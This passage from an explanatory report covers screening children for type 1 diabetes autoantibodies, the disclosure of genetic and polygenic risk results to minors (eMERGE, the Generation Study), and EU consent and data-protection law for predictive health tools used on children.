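Laboratories look for antibodies against four proteins: insulin, GAD65, IA-2 and ZnT8. *International consensus guidance for general population screening for islet autoantibodies* (Ziegler, Rewers and colleagues, 2026) sets out how doctors classify the results.

| Classification | Antibodies | Blood sugar | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| At increased risk | One | Normal | None |
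| Stage 1 | Two or more | Normal | None |
| Stage 2 | Usually two or more | Abnormal | None |
| Stage 3 | Present | Persistently high | Usually |

Stages 1 and 2 together are early-stage type 1 diabetes. Stage 3 is the illness doctors have always called type 1 diabetes, and people who have it usually need insulin for life.

The best-known programme is Fr1da, in the German state of Bavaria. *Yield of a Public Health Screening of Children for Islet Autoantibodies* (Ziegler, Kick and colleagues, 2020) reports its first results. Between 2015 and 2019, paediatricians tested 90,632 children aged 2 to 5 at routine check-ups, and 280 of them (0.31%) had two or more antibodies. The researchers estimate that 24.9% of these children reached stage 3 within three years, or about 9% a year. In Colorado, the Autoimmunity Screening for Kids (ASK) study tested 34,110 children aged 1 to 17. Over an average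 of three years, 29% of those with several antibodies reached stage 3.

The risk keeps rising after that. The 2026 consensus cites an analysis of children with a raised genetic risk, in which a single test at age 10 had a PPV of 66% for diabetes by 18. *Psychosocial implications, acceptability and ethics of screening for paediatric type 1 diabetes* (Quinn, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent programmes tell parents a child with two or more antibodies is almost certain to develop the disease eventually.

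### A much stronger prediction than a questionnaire

A three-year risk of 25% is no higher than the figure for the "high risk for psychosis" label, but that label applies to people already seeking psychiatric help, among whom psychosis is fairly common. Stage 3 diabetes was much rarer in Fr1da, where only 56 of the 90,632 children were known to have reached it within three years. The antibody test had flagged 54 of them, with a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of 99.8%.

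If the Bavarian paediatricians had used a questionnaire with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%, like the invented clinic's model at the start, they would have flagged about 18,000 children, compared with 280 for the antibody test. Those 18,000 would have included 39 of the 56, a PPV of 0.2%.

The disease was probably still developing in most of the flagged children who were well after three years, so flagging them was not a false alarm in the usual sense. The antibodies are signs of an immune attack that has already begun, whereas the IDEA score uses facts about a teenager's life that make depression more likely.

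The sensitivity estimate is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers did not systematically look for diabetes among children who tested negative. A single test also misses children who develop antibodies later. The consensus therefore recommends testing at ages 2 to 4, and repeating a negative test at 6 to 8 and again at 10 to 15.

The test is much worse at predicting when a child will fall ill than whether they will. *Consensus guidance for monitoring individuals* warns that stage 3 could be months or years away, and that this uncertainty is stressful. A mother may learn that her three-year-old will almost certainly need insulin, but not whether he will need it before he starts school or after he finishes.

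### Testing again before telling

Early-stage type 1 diabetes is so rare that even a very good first test mostly flags healthy children. If a programme tested 100,000 children, a test with 97% specificity would wrongly flag about 3,000, while about 300 would have the disease. If a different test on a new blood sample also wrongly flagged 3% of those 3,000, about 90 false positives would remain.

Under the consensus "rule of 2s", a diagnosis should require two antibodies, found by two laboratory methods in two separate blood samples. The rule reduces false alarms but misses more real cases, and some families get results that fit neither category.

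In Fr1da, the paediatrician took a few drops of blood at the check-up. If the laboratory found several antibodies, the paediatrician asked for a second sample, from a vein, and told the family the diagnosis only if that sample confirmed the result. A diabetes clinic near their home then offered a glucose test to determine the child's stage of diabetes, taught the parents about the disease and arranged visits every two to six months. Of the 261 families whose child did not already have stage 3 diabetes, 220 (84%) accepted.

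Parents can already infer from the request for more blood that something may be wrong, much as they can from SmartCHANGE's referral message. Thirteen children in Fr1da never gave a second sample, so nobody confirmed or ruled out their families' suspicion.

In the consensus, Ziegler and colleagues recommend that someone who can answer questions explain a positive result in person or by phone. They rule out automated emails, texts and standard letters. They also advise against the words "positive" and "negative", which parents can take to mean good and bad news. But they acknowledge that many health services have to release test results without delay, so a parent may see the result online before anyone calls.

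### How parents reacted

Fr1da measured parents' distress with the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, on which 4 or less means little or no depression. ASK and TEDDY used the State Anxiety Inventory (SAI), scored from 20 to 80, on which a score above 40 suggests clinically important anxiety. TEDDY is a study in Europe and the United States that follows children with a high genetic risk from birth.

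| Parents | Measure | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fr1da mothers | Median PHQ-9 | 3 at staging | 2 after 12 months |
| Fr1da fathers | Median PHQ-9 | 2 at staging | 0 after 12 months |
| ASK parents | Share above 40 on SAI | 74% at first follow-up | 69% about six months later |
| TEDDY mothers | Share above 40 on SAI | 57% after one year | 43% after three years |
| TEDDY fathers | Share above 40 on SAI | 44% after one year | 34% after three years |

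In Fr1da, mothers and fathers of children without antibodies both had a median PHQ-9 score of 2, so a positive antibody result was associated with a difference of one point among mothers and none among fathers. These scores can't be compared directly with ASK's figures, which look far worse, because the two programmes measured different things. The PHQ-9 measures depression and would largely miss the worry of a mother who is very anxious about diabetes but not depressed.

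High SAI scores are also common before any antibodies appear. In TEDDY, 47% of mothers scored above 40 when they joined, having learned only that their child had a high genetic risk. The 57% with high scores a year after a confirmed result therefore reflects a smaller increase than it first seems to.

The Fr1da figures have weaknesses too. The researchers did not measure parents' mood before telling them their child's result, and parents did not return 24% of the questionnaires at staging and 42% at 12 months. Parents who were coping badly may have been less likely to reply.

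Parents whose child had fallen ill without being screened had higher PHQ-9 scores (median 5 for mothers and 4 for fathers). This suggests that an early warning is easier to bear than a sudden diagnosis. But most families who get the warning will later face a diagnosis too. Quinn and colleagues describe one study that followed families past that point. Parents in the screened group had less parenting stress than other parents of newly diagnosed children, but were just as anxious about diabetes in the first year.

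Anxiety may also fall because parents stop believing the result. In the studies that Quinn and colleagues reviewed, parents' estimates of their child's risk became less accurate over time, usually because they came to underestimate it. Some forgot the result, and others were reassured when their child stayed healthy. Mothers with a more accurate idea of the risk tended to be more anxious. Calm parents may therefore have adapted well, or they may have stopped watching for symptoms.

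Few parents (between 1% and 9%) took extreme or restrictive steps, such as limiting the child's contact with other children, giving medicines or vitamins, or deciding not to have another baby. Ziegler and colleagues also list very low-carbohydrate diets and excessive exercise among the possible harms of screening, and note that neither has been shown to delay the disease.

### False and uncertain results

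Many children with only one antibody later test negative, and according to the consensus, nobody knows how well a single antibody predicts diabetes in the general population. In ASK, 6.3% of children with one antibody of the more predictive kind reached stage 3, compared with 29% of those with several. Yet the parents of these single-antibody children were about as anxious as the parents of children with several antibodies.

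There is less evidence about results that turn out to be wrong. The consensus warns that a false positive can cause anxiety and depression even after a doctor corrects it, but gives no figures. Fr1da surveyed parents of children with confirmed antibodies and parents of children without any, so its questionnaires do not show how parents felt while waiting for the second test.

False reassurance seems to be rare in the short term. Only four of the 89,912 Bavarian children without a positive result were known to have developed diabetes by July 2019, and three of the four had one antibody at diagnosis. Programmes still need to teach every family the symptoms, such as constant thirst.

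### What children themselves felt

Quinn and colleagues reviewed 70 articles, of which only 12 included children's views. They conclude that the psychological effect of the programmes on children is still unknown. Most children in Fr1da were too young to fill in a questionnaire.

In *Autoantibody screening in children who are first-degree relatives*, Yılmaz, Kızılay and colleagues (2026) tested 440 Turkish children who had a parent, brother or sister with type 1 diabetes for autoantibodies. Of those aged 8 to 18, 192 completed a 41-item anxiety questionnaire before the test and again 15 to 30 minutes after hearing the result. Anxiety rose sharply in children with antibodies, with an effect size of 1.31 (researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large), and fell in children without them, with an effect size of 0.62. Parents reacted even more strongly to a positive result, with an effect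 size of 2.19.

In the whole study, 59 of the 72 children who tested positive for antibodies had only one, an uncertain result that does not count as early-stage diabetes. The programme counselled the families as it gave them the result, but this did not prevent the immediate shock.

The study cannot show how long the shock lasted. The questionnaire covers general problems such as avoiding school, which can hardly change in half an hour, so the children's answers probably reflected how upset they were at that moment. All of them had also seen the disease in their family. An American study in Quinn and colleagues' review is more reassuring, because children's anxiety fell below the clinical threshold within four to six months. Some of those children regretted taking part at first, but only 10% still did at follow-up.

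Many children don't understand their screening result. Among ten-year-olds at increased risk, 29% knew their risk was raised, 31% underestimated it and 40% were unsure. At 15, only 42% had an accurate idea of their risk. Children in such a group may show little distress partly because nobody has explained the result to them properly.

Researchers are starting to ask children themselves more often. TEDDY measures children's anxiety about their own risk every year from age 10, according to *Child and mother study satisfaction in a longitudinal study of children*. *Protocol for a feasibility and acceptability study* describes ELSA, a British screening study in which children over 8 with antibodies fill in an anxiety and depression questionnaire under their parents' supervision. A parent's presence may make the answers less honest, as with Duke's waiting-room questionnaire.

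### Fewer emergencies

Many children learn that they have type 1 diabetes only when they reach hospital with diabetic ketoacidosis. In this condition, the body has too little insulin, so it burns fat for energy and the blood becomes acidic, which can be fatal. Even one episode can detectably affect thinking and memory.

Of the 62 children with early-stage diabetes in Fr1da who had reached stage 3 by the 2020 paper, two (3.2%) had ketoacidosis, compared with 21% to 36% of newly diagnosed children in Germany. At the national rates, 13 to 22 of the 62 would have had it, so the programme may have prevented 11 to 20 cases. In Colorado, ketoacidosis occurred in 4.5% of children identified by ASK and 58% of unscreened children.

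Figures from one American diabetes centre suggest that the check-ups matter as well as the warning. Among children with early-stage diabetes, the rate of ketoacidosis was 4.9% in those the centre monitored and 21.4% in those who did not take part in active follow-up. The rate in the surrounding region was 48.5%. However, parents who keep appointments may also be quicker to notice symptoms. In the Fr1da paper, Ziegler and colleagues say that only a randomised trial could show whether screening reduces ketoacidosis or affects parents' distress.

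### A drug that delays the disease

Children receive teplizumab, which acts on the immune system, through a daily drip for 14 days. It delays the move from stage 2 to stage 3 by a median of 2.7 years but does not cure the disease.

The United States first approved teplizumab in November 2022, for patients aged eight and over with stage 2 disease. On 20 April 2026, it lowered the minimum age to one, according to epocrates' *Tzield approved to delay onset of stage 3 type 1 diabetes* (2026). The evidence for younger children is limited. AJMC's *FDA Expands Teplizumab-mzwv Approval to Young Children With Stage 2 T1D* (2026) reports that the supporting trial followed 23 participants, with an average age of 4.8 years, for about a year. The trial had no comparison group, so it could test the drug's safety but not how long the drug delays diabetes in toddlers.

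On 12 June 2026, the US drug regulator, the FDA (2026), also granted teplizumab accelerated approval to slow the loss of insulin production in patients aged 8 to 17 who have recently reached stage 3. Britain approved the drug in August 2025 and the European Union in January 2026. Canada allows its sale, but the national drug agency has recommended against public funding.

Most children are not eligible for the drug when their families first hear the result. Of the 280 Bavarian children, only 17 were at stage 2 when doctors first staged them, while 196 were at stage 1. More become eligible later. By July 2024, 309 of the 435 children staged in Fr1da (71%) had reached stage 2. For the others, the result is useful mainly because their parents know which symptoms to watch for and whom to call.

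### Italy's screening law

In 2023 Italy became the first country to pass a law on national screening for type 1 diabetes. Law 130/2023 also covers coeliac disease. It requires the health service to offer testing to children aged 1 to 17, but families can decline.

Italy began with a pilot in Lombardy, Marche, Campania and Sardinia. *Study protocol of D1Ce Screen* describes a plan to test 5,363 children at ages 2, 6 and 10. The family's own paediatrician explains the study and obtains written informed consent. As of September 2026, screening was still in a preliminary phase while the authorities assessed whether the health service could sustain it.

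Early results show fewer cases of ketoacidosis in the pilot regions than in unscreened ones. The consensus attributes this to greater awareness of the symptoms, especially among doctors. The antibody tests are unlikely to be the main reason, because at the Bavarian rate a pilot of this size would find about 16 children with early-stage diabetes, too few to change a region's figures much. If greater awareness is the reason, a campaign about symptoms such as thirst and weight loss could provide part of the benefit without giving any family a prediction.

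Support after a positive result may be hard to provide nationally. *Optimizing Type 1 Diabetes Screening in People With Family History* reports that 41% of Italian diabetes centres have no psychologist and 36% no dietitian.

### Choosing whom to test, and when

Testing only children who have a parent, brother or sister with type 1 diabetes would be cheaper, but it would miss most cases. Of the 280 Bavarian children with early-stage diabetes, only 32 (11%) had such a relative.

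Genetic risk scores can identify more at-risk children. Children with the highest scores may have up to 25 times the usual risk of early-stage diabetes. But the consensus favours testing everyone for antibodies, partly because genetic screening complicates consent and some families do not return for the later tests. In Fr1da, the genetic score also did not predict which children with antibodies would reach stage 3 soonest.

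Statistical models have been more useful for timing. Researchers who analysed records of 6,722 children found that the best age for a single test was 4, and that two tests, at about 2 and 6, worked better. *Progression likelihood score identifies substages of presymptomatic type 1 diabetes* describes a score, used after a positive result, that groups children with early-stage disease by how likely they are to progress. Clinics could then see high-scoring children more often, though parents would have a second prediction to understand.

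### Which features made the news bearable

Families in Fr1da got a repeat test, an explanation from a doctor they knew, lessons about the disease and regular check-ups. In a later survey, 85% of parents were satisfied with how their doctor had told them the test result. Each of the four measures probably helped, but families received them together, so the study cannot show which ones mattered.

Fr1da's parents coped before any drug was approved, so coping did not depend on having one. Some may still have drawn hope from a possible treatment, since half of the children at stage 1 joined a trial of oral insulin. In studies that Quinn and colleagues reviewed, however, 74% to 87% of parents wanted the result even if nothing could prevent the disease. Most of the parents surveyed had volunteered for research, and those who refuse screening may feel differently.

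ELSA comes closer to testing a single feature, the conversation with a clinician. Parents complete anxiety questionnaires after they get the result and again after a clinician has talked to them for 30 to 60 minutes. Every family gets the conversation, so any improvement could also be due to the passing of time. Researchers could randomly assign some families to have the conversation on the day of the result and others a week later, then compare the two groups' anxiety just before the second group's appointment.

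Repeat testing would be the hardest part of diabetes screening to copy in AI tools. Doctors can check an antibody result by testing a new blood sample, but the only way to recheck a teenager's high IDEA score is to ask the same questions again.

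## Genetic risk results in childhood and the choice of when to disclose them

A genetic test at birth can show a risk of future illness, but the child will have the same DNA at 18, so doctors can delay the test for years and still get the result. British geneticists published guidance on testing children in 1994, and two American societies followed in 1995. According to *Predictive Genetic Testing of Children for Adult-Onset Conditions*, the main advice has barely changed since then. It is to delay testing until the child is old enough to decide, unless the test has a medical benefit now.

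### What the guidelines recommend

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) issued joint guidance in 2013 and reaffirmed it in 2018, according to ELSIhub, an online library on the ethics of genetics. The reasoning behind the guidance is in ACMG's technical report, *Ethical and policy issues in genetic testing and screening of children*.

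Doctors may test children early if a disease starts in childhood or if treatment in childhood would reduce later harm. For example, familial adenomatous polyposis is an inherited condition that leads to bowel cancer, so doctors test children at risk before adolescence to find out who needs a colonoscopy every year. In such cases the parents' decision overrides the child's objection.

If the disease starts in adulthood and nothing done before then would help, the two bodies recommend waiting to test. A teenager's refusal of the test is final. The two bodies allow exceptions to waiting, for instance when the uncertainty is a heavy burden on the family and a mature adolescent also wants the test. Doctors may also test a young child to relieve "disabling parental anxiety". That exception is hard to limit, since parents who ask for such a test are usually worried already.

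Other bodies take a similar position. The US National Society of Genetic Counselors, in a statement revised in 2025 (NSGC (2017)), "generally discourages" testing healthy minors for adult-onset conditions, but adds that families may need to reconsider the decision over time. The European Society of Human Genetics discourages such testing until the person can understand the implications, unless effective treatment or prevention exists. Its recommendations date from 2009, and *Ethical and Psychosocial Issues Associated with Genetic Testing* argues that they need updating because of advances in genetics.

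A new treatment can change whether doctors should test healthy children for a disease. Doctors used to test the healthy brothers and sisters of children with spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, mainly to help them plan their own families, so they waited until the siblings were adults. *Perspectives in genetic counseling for spinal muscular atrophy* describes how treatment before symptoms reopened the question of whether to test siblings in childhood. *Practice Recommendations for Genetic Testing of Ataxias* likewise allows doctors to consider testing a healthy child with a family history if an approved childhood treatment exists.

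### The case for waiting and the replies

*Opportunistic genomic screening*, a set of European recommendations, distinguishes two arguments for delaying disclosure. The first is that the child has a right to an open future, which here means deciding for herself what to learn about her genes. The second is that knowing about a risk may overshadow her development. Evidence that children cope well would address the second argument but not the first, because a child who copes well has still lost the chance to decide.

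Adults' behaviour supports the first argument. ACMG reports that 84% to 98% of adults express interest in a hypothetical test for cancer risk, but only about half of those at risk take one. For Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disease with no cure, fewer than 20% of those at risk take the test. If parents had 100 at-risk children tested for Huntington's, more than 80 would probably learn something they would not have sought as adults.

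One reply is that early knowledge gives a child time to adjust and make realistic plans. Someone who grows up knowing may avoid the shock and resentment of finding out later that her parents knew. *Engaging Adolescents and Young Adults in Decisions* describes recent scholarship that treats future autonomy as one of several interests, including a minor's interest in having a say now.

Disclosing a child's result may also benefit her parents. If her DNA contains a variant that causes cancer in adults, she probably inherited it from a parent, who may already be at risk. ACMG therefore advises that when a child has her genome sequenced for another medical reason, her parents should have the chance to learn about some adult-onset risks. *Pediatric reporting of genomic results study (PROGRESS)* points out that this conflicts with ACMG's advice to defer testing. A hospital can't easily warn a parent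 while withholding the child's result, because telling the parent to get tested reveals what it found. It could avoid this problem by offering parents their own test when it sequences the child.

The most practical objection to waiting until adulthood is that the person may never be told. ACMG would like hospitals to tell people, once they are adults, that a childhood result exists and let them choose whether to see it. It admits that nobody knows how to do this in a fragmented health system.

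There are options between testing in childhood and waiting until adulthood. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* describes the approaches of two hospitals in an earlier phase of eMERGE, an American research network. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia withheld results about adult-onset conditions from everyone under 18. Cincinnati Children's Hospital planned for 200 adolescents and their parents to choose together which conditions to hear about.

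### How children coped with genetic results

When the early guidelines discouraged testing, there was hardly any evidence on its effects. Their writers feared that a child would become anxious, see herself as ill, blame a relative or mistake ordinary symptoms for the disease, and that her parents would treat her as fragile.

ACMG concluded that the evidence available by 2013 showed less harm than people had expected. Minors seemed able to fit the risk into their self-image and plans. But the studies mostly covered white families with higher incomes and more education. ACMG's summary also gives no sample sizes or separate results for anxiety, self-image and family relations, so it is weak evidence that uncommon harms don't occur.

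ACMG also cites a review of carrier testing. Carriers have one copy of a variant that usually causes disease only in people with two copies, so most stay healthy. The review found little sign of harm or benefit to children's wellbeing, but warned that the methods might have missed important effects on emotions, self-perception and social life.

Children who have predictive tests usually have an affected relative, so their families are already wondering about the risk, whereas screening can reveal a risk to families who had not considered it. *Outcomes of Returning Medically Actionable Genomic Results in Pediatric Research* notes that few studies have followed larger groups of children after results of this kind. The type 1 diabetes programmes provide some evidence, though mostly about parents.

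### eMERGE's risk reports

The eMERGE network has sent genetic risk reports to 23,840 Americans aged 3 to 75. Each report combines family history, rare variants in single genes, clinical data for some conditions and a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many common variants:

score = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + β₃g₃ + …

Each g is the number of copies of a variant the person has (0, 1 or 2), and each β is that variant's weight, taken from earlier studies. The score is a weighted sum, like the IDEA depression score, but with far more terms.

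Children can receive polygenic results for asthma, type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes and obesity, according to *Yes, Genetic Disease Risk Information Can Be Shared Responsibly* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026). Results for heart disease, several cancers and other conditions are for adults only. The network that chose the conditions also considered depression but dropped it because a score for several ancestries was not far enough along in development and validation.

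*Selection, optimization and validation of ten chronic disease polygenic risk scores* (Lennon, Kottyan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network's working group for each condition chose the percentile above which a score counts as high. Omnicuris (2026) gives the cut-off for adult heart disease as the top 5%. The groups based their choices partly on whether the difference between people above the cut-off and the rest was statistically significant. Statistical significance is a poor reason for a threshold, because in a large enough sample even a tiny difference is significant. It also leaves out the balance between missed cases and needless interventions, which Van Calster and colleagues consider central to the choice.

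A percentile cutoff also labels a fixed share of people "high risk", however likely they are to fall ill, and each extra condition adds more people. Among the first 2,500 participants, 581 (23%) had a high polygenic score for at least one condition. When family history and single-gene results were also counted, nearly 35% of participants were at "high risk" of at least one condition. The polygenic result is given only as "high risk" or "not high risk", with no probability. Lennon and colleagues acknowledge that a person's risk by a given age would be more useful, but say that the data to calculate it are lacking for many conditions.

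In *Attitudes among Parents towards Return of Disease-Related Polygenic Risk Scores*, researchers gave 40 African American and Hispanic parents an invented report that put their child at high risk of asthma or type 2 diabetes. The parents valued the information, but many did not fully understand it. Their understanding depended on how the report framed the risk, their family history and the child's health.

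### When the hospital could not reach the family

The network tried to explain the more serious results by phone, by video or in person. *Return of genome-informed risk-assessment results for common conditions* (2026) reports that 4,911 people qualified for a conversation, and that staff completed it for 78.5% of the adults but 67.5% of the children. The main obstacle was reaching the family. People who owned their home or had more education were more likely to have the conversation.

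The result went into the medical record anyway, so about one in three of these children had a "high risk" label on file that nobody from the study had explained to the family. A doctor might raise it at an appointment about something else, or a parent might come across it online. If staff can't reach a third of families soon after the test, a plan to contact the children ten years later would probably miss many of them.

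The trial's main outcome is the number of new healthcare actions, such as tests and referrals, within six months of the result. The researchers are also counting new diagnoses and preventive treatments over a year. More referrals would show that doctors took the reports seriously, but not that children became healthier. As of July 2026, Birmingham Medical News' *Genetic Risk Information Could Improve Disease Prevention* (2026) said the study was tracking these outcomes, and gave no results for children. The outcome study that Omnicuris describes concerns heart disease, which eMERGE reports only to adults.

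The researchers also plan to compare high-risk people who had the conversation with those who did not. This comparison will not isolate the effect of the conversation, because the families who answered the phone were already better off and might have followed the same advice in a letter.

### Why a score predicts less well for some children

The weights come from studies in which most participants have European ancestry. Those studies look for variants that are more common in people with a disease, but such a variant is often just a marker that people tend to inherit along with a harmful variant. Suppose 90% of Europeans with a marker also have the harmful variant, so the marker gets a large weight. In another population, where only 30% of people with the marker have the harmful variant, the same weight would raise the scores of many people who don't have the harmful variant. The studies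 can also miss harmful variants that are rare in Europe but common elsewhere.

Average scores also differ between populations, partly for reasons unrelated to disease. If one group's average is a standard deviation higher than the European average, a cut-off that labels 5% of Europeans as high risk will label about 26% of that group. To correct for this, eMERGE estimates each participant's ancestry from their DNA and adjusts the score, using genetic data from 13,475 people in another American study. The adjustment makes the share of people labelled high risk similar across groups, but it can't make the label equally accurate because the score's weights stay the same.

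Lennon and colleagues report how much a high score multiplies the odds of disease in each group. They do not give the obesity figures, which another research team planned to publish.

| Condition | European | African American | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1.95 | 1.83 | 3.12 | No data |
| Type 1 diabetes | 12.97 | 20.45 | No data | No data |
| Type 2 diabetes | 4.21 | 2.55 | 6.87 | 4.58 |

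As expected, the score is clearly weaker for type 2 diabetes in African Americans, where the confidence interval (2.09 to 3.11) lies entirely below the European one (3.66 to 4.84). If 10% of people without the label developed the disease in both groups, a high score would mean a risk of about 32% for a European American child and 22% for an African American child, but their reports would use the same words. The higher figure for type 1 diabetes in African Americans could be due to chance, because the intervals overlap.

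The network accepted a score if it worked in at least two of the four groups. A Hispanic child could therefore receive a type 1 diabetes result even though the paper has no figure for Hispanic people. About a quarter of the first 2,500 participants described themselves as Hispanic.

Even the largest number in the European column, odds 13 times higher, corresponds to a small absolute risk. If 3 in 1,000 children without the label develop type 1 diabetes, just under 4% of children with it would, and about 96 in 100 would never get the disease.

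### The Generation Study's shorter list

England's Generation Study looks for rare diseases in which one or two faulty copies of a gene usually cause the illness. It aims to sequence the genomes of 100,000 newborns, and by March 2026 it had recruited half of them, according to Digital Health's *Major genomics data study hits recruitment milestone* (2026). The health service's ten-year plan aims to offer sequencing to every baby in England by 2035.

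Genomics England, the government-owned company that runs the study, reviewed more than 900 genes. Genomics Education Programme's *The Generation Study* sets out the four conditions for inclusion:

- Strong evidence shows that the variant causes the disease, and the test detects it reliably.
- Most people with the variant would become seriously ill without a diagnosis.
- Treatment before symptoms works substantially better than treatment after them, and should normally start by age five.
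- Every family in England can get the treatment.

About 200 diseases met the study's criteria. Laboratories sequence the whole genome but analyse only the genes on the list, so they do not look for Huntington's disease or adult cancer risks. The study also does not report variants whose effect is uncertain. It applies the guidelines' rule strictly, with no exception for anxious parents.

Some families still wait a long time for symptoms to appear. Genomics England's *Participant Information Sheet* (2024) gives parents the example of a baby who seems well but will probably fall ill within two years and needs a check-up every six months. It also states that some families would rather not know.

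UCL's *Generation Study* (2025), an independent evaluation, covers 18,533 babies born by October 2025. The test flagged a suspected disease in 65 of them, and doctors had confirmed a disease in 26. At least 40% of the flags were correct, a much higher share than for most predictions from questionnaires and phone data.

Parents with a confirmed result averaged 5.9 on an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, compared with 3.4 among parents whose baby had no suspected condition. Only eight parents with a confirmed result answered, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Seven of the eight were satisfied with the process overall. The preliminary analysis includes no parents whose baby turned out not to have the suspected disease, so it can't show how a false alarm affects parents.

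Babies with a disease found by screening and then confirmed were admitted to hospital at a quarter of the rate of children diagnosed with similar diseases in the usual way. Early treatment may explain part of this difference, but only 19 of these babies had hospital data. Screening also finds some babies who are still well, whereas doctors usually diagnose children who are already sick.

### What happens at 16

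Some of the experts who helped design the study told UCL they were troubled that parents consent for the baby. They were also concerned that parents had to agree to the test and to long-term storage of the baby's genome at the same time. Approved researchers, including some at drug companies, can use the stored data without seeing names.

When the child is about 16, Genomics England will ask whether she wants to stay in the study. If it can't reach her after a reasonable number of attempts, it will withdraw her. The study then stops collecting her health records, destroys any leftover blood and allows no new research on her data, but research that has already begun can continue.

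This default respects young people who never agreed to take part, but it may also disadvantage them. If researchers come across a serious, treatable condition in a participant's DNA, they can have the health service contact the family, though they expect this to be very rare. Families of people who have withdrawn aren't contacted, so a 16-year-old who has moved house and missed the letters could miss a warning she would have wanted.

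### Waiting for a score that keeps changing

The rule of waiting until adulthood to disclose a result assumes that the adult can still learn what the child was not told, which is true of a gene variant. A polygenic score is less stable because researchers revise its weights, even though the DNA stays the same. An AI score can change because the child has changed, the developers have retrained the model, or both.

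Withholding results until adulthood makes no sense for short-term predictions. If a clinic kept Duke's one-year forecast for a 13-year-old until she turned 18, the forecast period would have ended years earlier. A forecast of low mood this week would be useless by next month. For these predictions, the clinic has to choose between telling someone now and never telling anyone.

For SmartCHANGE's prediction of disease by 65, the case for waiting is in one way stronger than in genetics. An 18-year-old who wants to know her risk can get a new score, based on her current health and probably on a better model, so she loses little by never seeing the one from when she was ten. But she could lose a great deal by waiting if changing her habits at ten would have prevented the disease. The guidelines would then favour acting early, but a study first has to show that the programme improves children's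 health.

Recalculating a risk score every year also gives the family a new decision each time, whereas they decide about a Huntington's test only once. False alarms add up, as they do with daily mood forecasts. If a healthy child had a 20% chance of a wrong "high risk" result each year, and the errors were independent, she would have an 89% chance of at least one in ten years. The true figure would be lower because the model uses many of the same facts each year, but a child near the threshold could still move in and out of the high-risk group without any change in her health.

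The Generation Study limits this by testing each baby only for the diseases on its list when she joins. According to Genomics England's *How we choose conditions*, the study will not re-analyse her genome if the list changes. Parents know what they have agreed to, but their baby may not be tested for a disease that becomes treatable a year later. An AI tool could follow a looser rule, in which the family agrees in advance which illnesses it may predict and at what ages, and is asked again before anything is added.

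A clinic can also wait to calculate an AI risk score until someone can act on it, so there is no result to hide in the meantime. A hospital that delays telling a child about a gene variant has to store the result, and a parent may find it. However, anyone with access to the child's data and the model could still calculate the score without asking her.

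## Consent and data protection law for predictive health tools used on minors

Suppose a school nurse in Amsterdam enrols a 13-year-old girl in a programme like SmartCHANGE. An app on the girl's phone records her sleep, exercise and diet, a model estimates her risk of heart disease by 65, and the nurse sees the result on a dashboard. *Benchmark of regulatory and ethical frameworks* (Sabbadini, Quinn and colleagues, 2023), the first of SmartCHANGE's legal reports, identifies three parts of such a tool that EU law regulates: the health data, the wearable device and the AI. Who must consent and who may see the score also depend on the country and on whether the nurse is running a trial or providing ordinary care.

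### A predicted illness counts as health data

The preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, includes information about a person's future health in health data and gives "disease risk" as an example. A child's risk score is therefore health data, even if the child is well or the prediction is wrong.

The legal status of the raw data is less obvious, since a bedtime is not medical information in itself. But the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in 2022 that ordinary data become sensitive if someone can infer sensitive facts from them. In 2024 it held that an online order for a pharmacy medicine is health data even if the medicine may be for someone else. By that reasoning, typing and movement data become health data once a company uses them to predict depression.

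The GDPR bans the use of health data unless an exception applies. Three exceptions matter here:

- The person gives explicit consent.
- A professional with a duty of confidentiality needs the data for care or preventive medicine.
- Researchers use the data under a law that provides safeguards.

Sabbadini and colleagues explain that SmartCHANGE relies on the research exception for its partners' older datasets and on consent for the children in its trial. A clinic that used the tool for routine care could probably rely on the care exception instead, without asking for consent under data protection law. The family would still have to agree to the check-up, but withdrawing consent would not be enough to stop the data processing.

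Consent also has to be free. That is harder to guarantee at school, where a pupil may not feel able to refuse the nurse.

### Two different ages of consent

Under Article 8 of the GDPR, each country chooses an age between 13 and 16 at which a child can consent to an online service's use of her data. This age applies only when a company offers the service directly to a child and relies on consent to use the data. National law separately determines who can agree to a blood test, a medical appointment or a research study.

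| Country | Age for online consent | Who agrees to ordinary medical care at 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 13 | The child, if she is mature enough |
| Portugal | 13 | A parent (the child can usually decide from 16) |
| Slovenia | 15 | Normally a parent (the law presumes that children under 15 can't decide) |
| Netherlands | 16 | Normally both the child and her parents |
| England | 13 | The child, if she understands enough, or a parent |

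A 13-year-old in Finland or Portugal can sign up for a predictive health app alone, but only the one in Finland might also be able to consent alone to the appointment that follows. A 13-year-old in the Netherlands needs a parent's consent to use the app, and the appointment normally requires the child's consent as well as the parents'.

The GDPR's preamble adds that a parent's consent should not be necessary for preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child. SmartCHANGE combines a tool that predicts heart disease in order to prevent it, which might qualify, with a game about growing a plant, which probably would not.

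### Coded records and anonymous records

If a hospital replaces a child's name with a code and keeps the key, her record is pseudonymous and still counts as personal data. If nobody can realistically identify her, the record is anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply. When Sabbadini and colleagues surveyed SmartCHANGE's partners, several used the two words interchangeably, and some had invented the verb "pseudo-anonymise".

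Lawyers have also disagreed about when data stops being personal. In a 2014 opinion, the EU's privacy regulators treated a copy of a dataset with the identifiers removed as personal data for as long as the original records existed. Sabbadini and colleagues reject this view because it would make even published statistics personal data. They prefer a test from the Court of Justice's 2016 *Breyer* ruling, under which data counts as personal depending on whether the particular holder has a lawful and practical way to identify someone.

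The report therefore advises partners to get a written description of how the supplier anonymised the data, check the data for identifying details on arrival, and promise by contract not to re-identify anyone. The contract is the weakest of these safeguards because a partner can break it, whereas *Breyer* concerned identification that the law prohibits or that is practically impossible. But the report also recommends the same security for anonymous and pseudonymous data, which limits the damage if someone mislabels the data.

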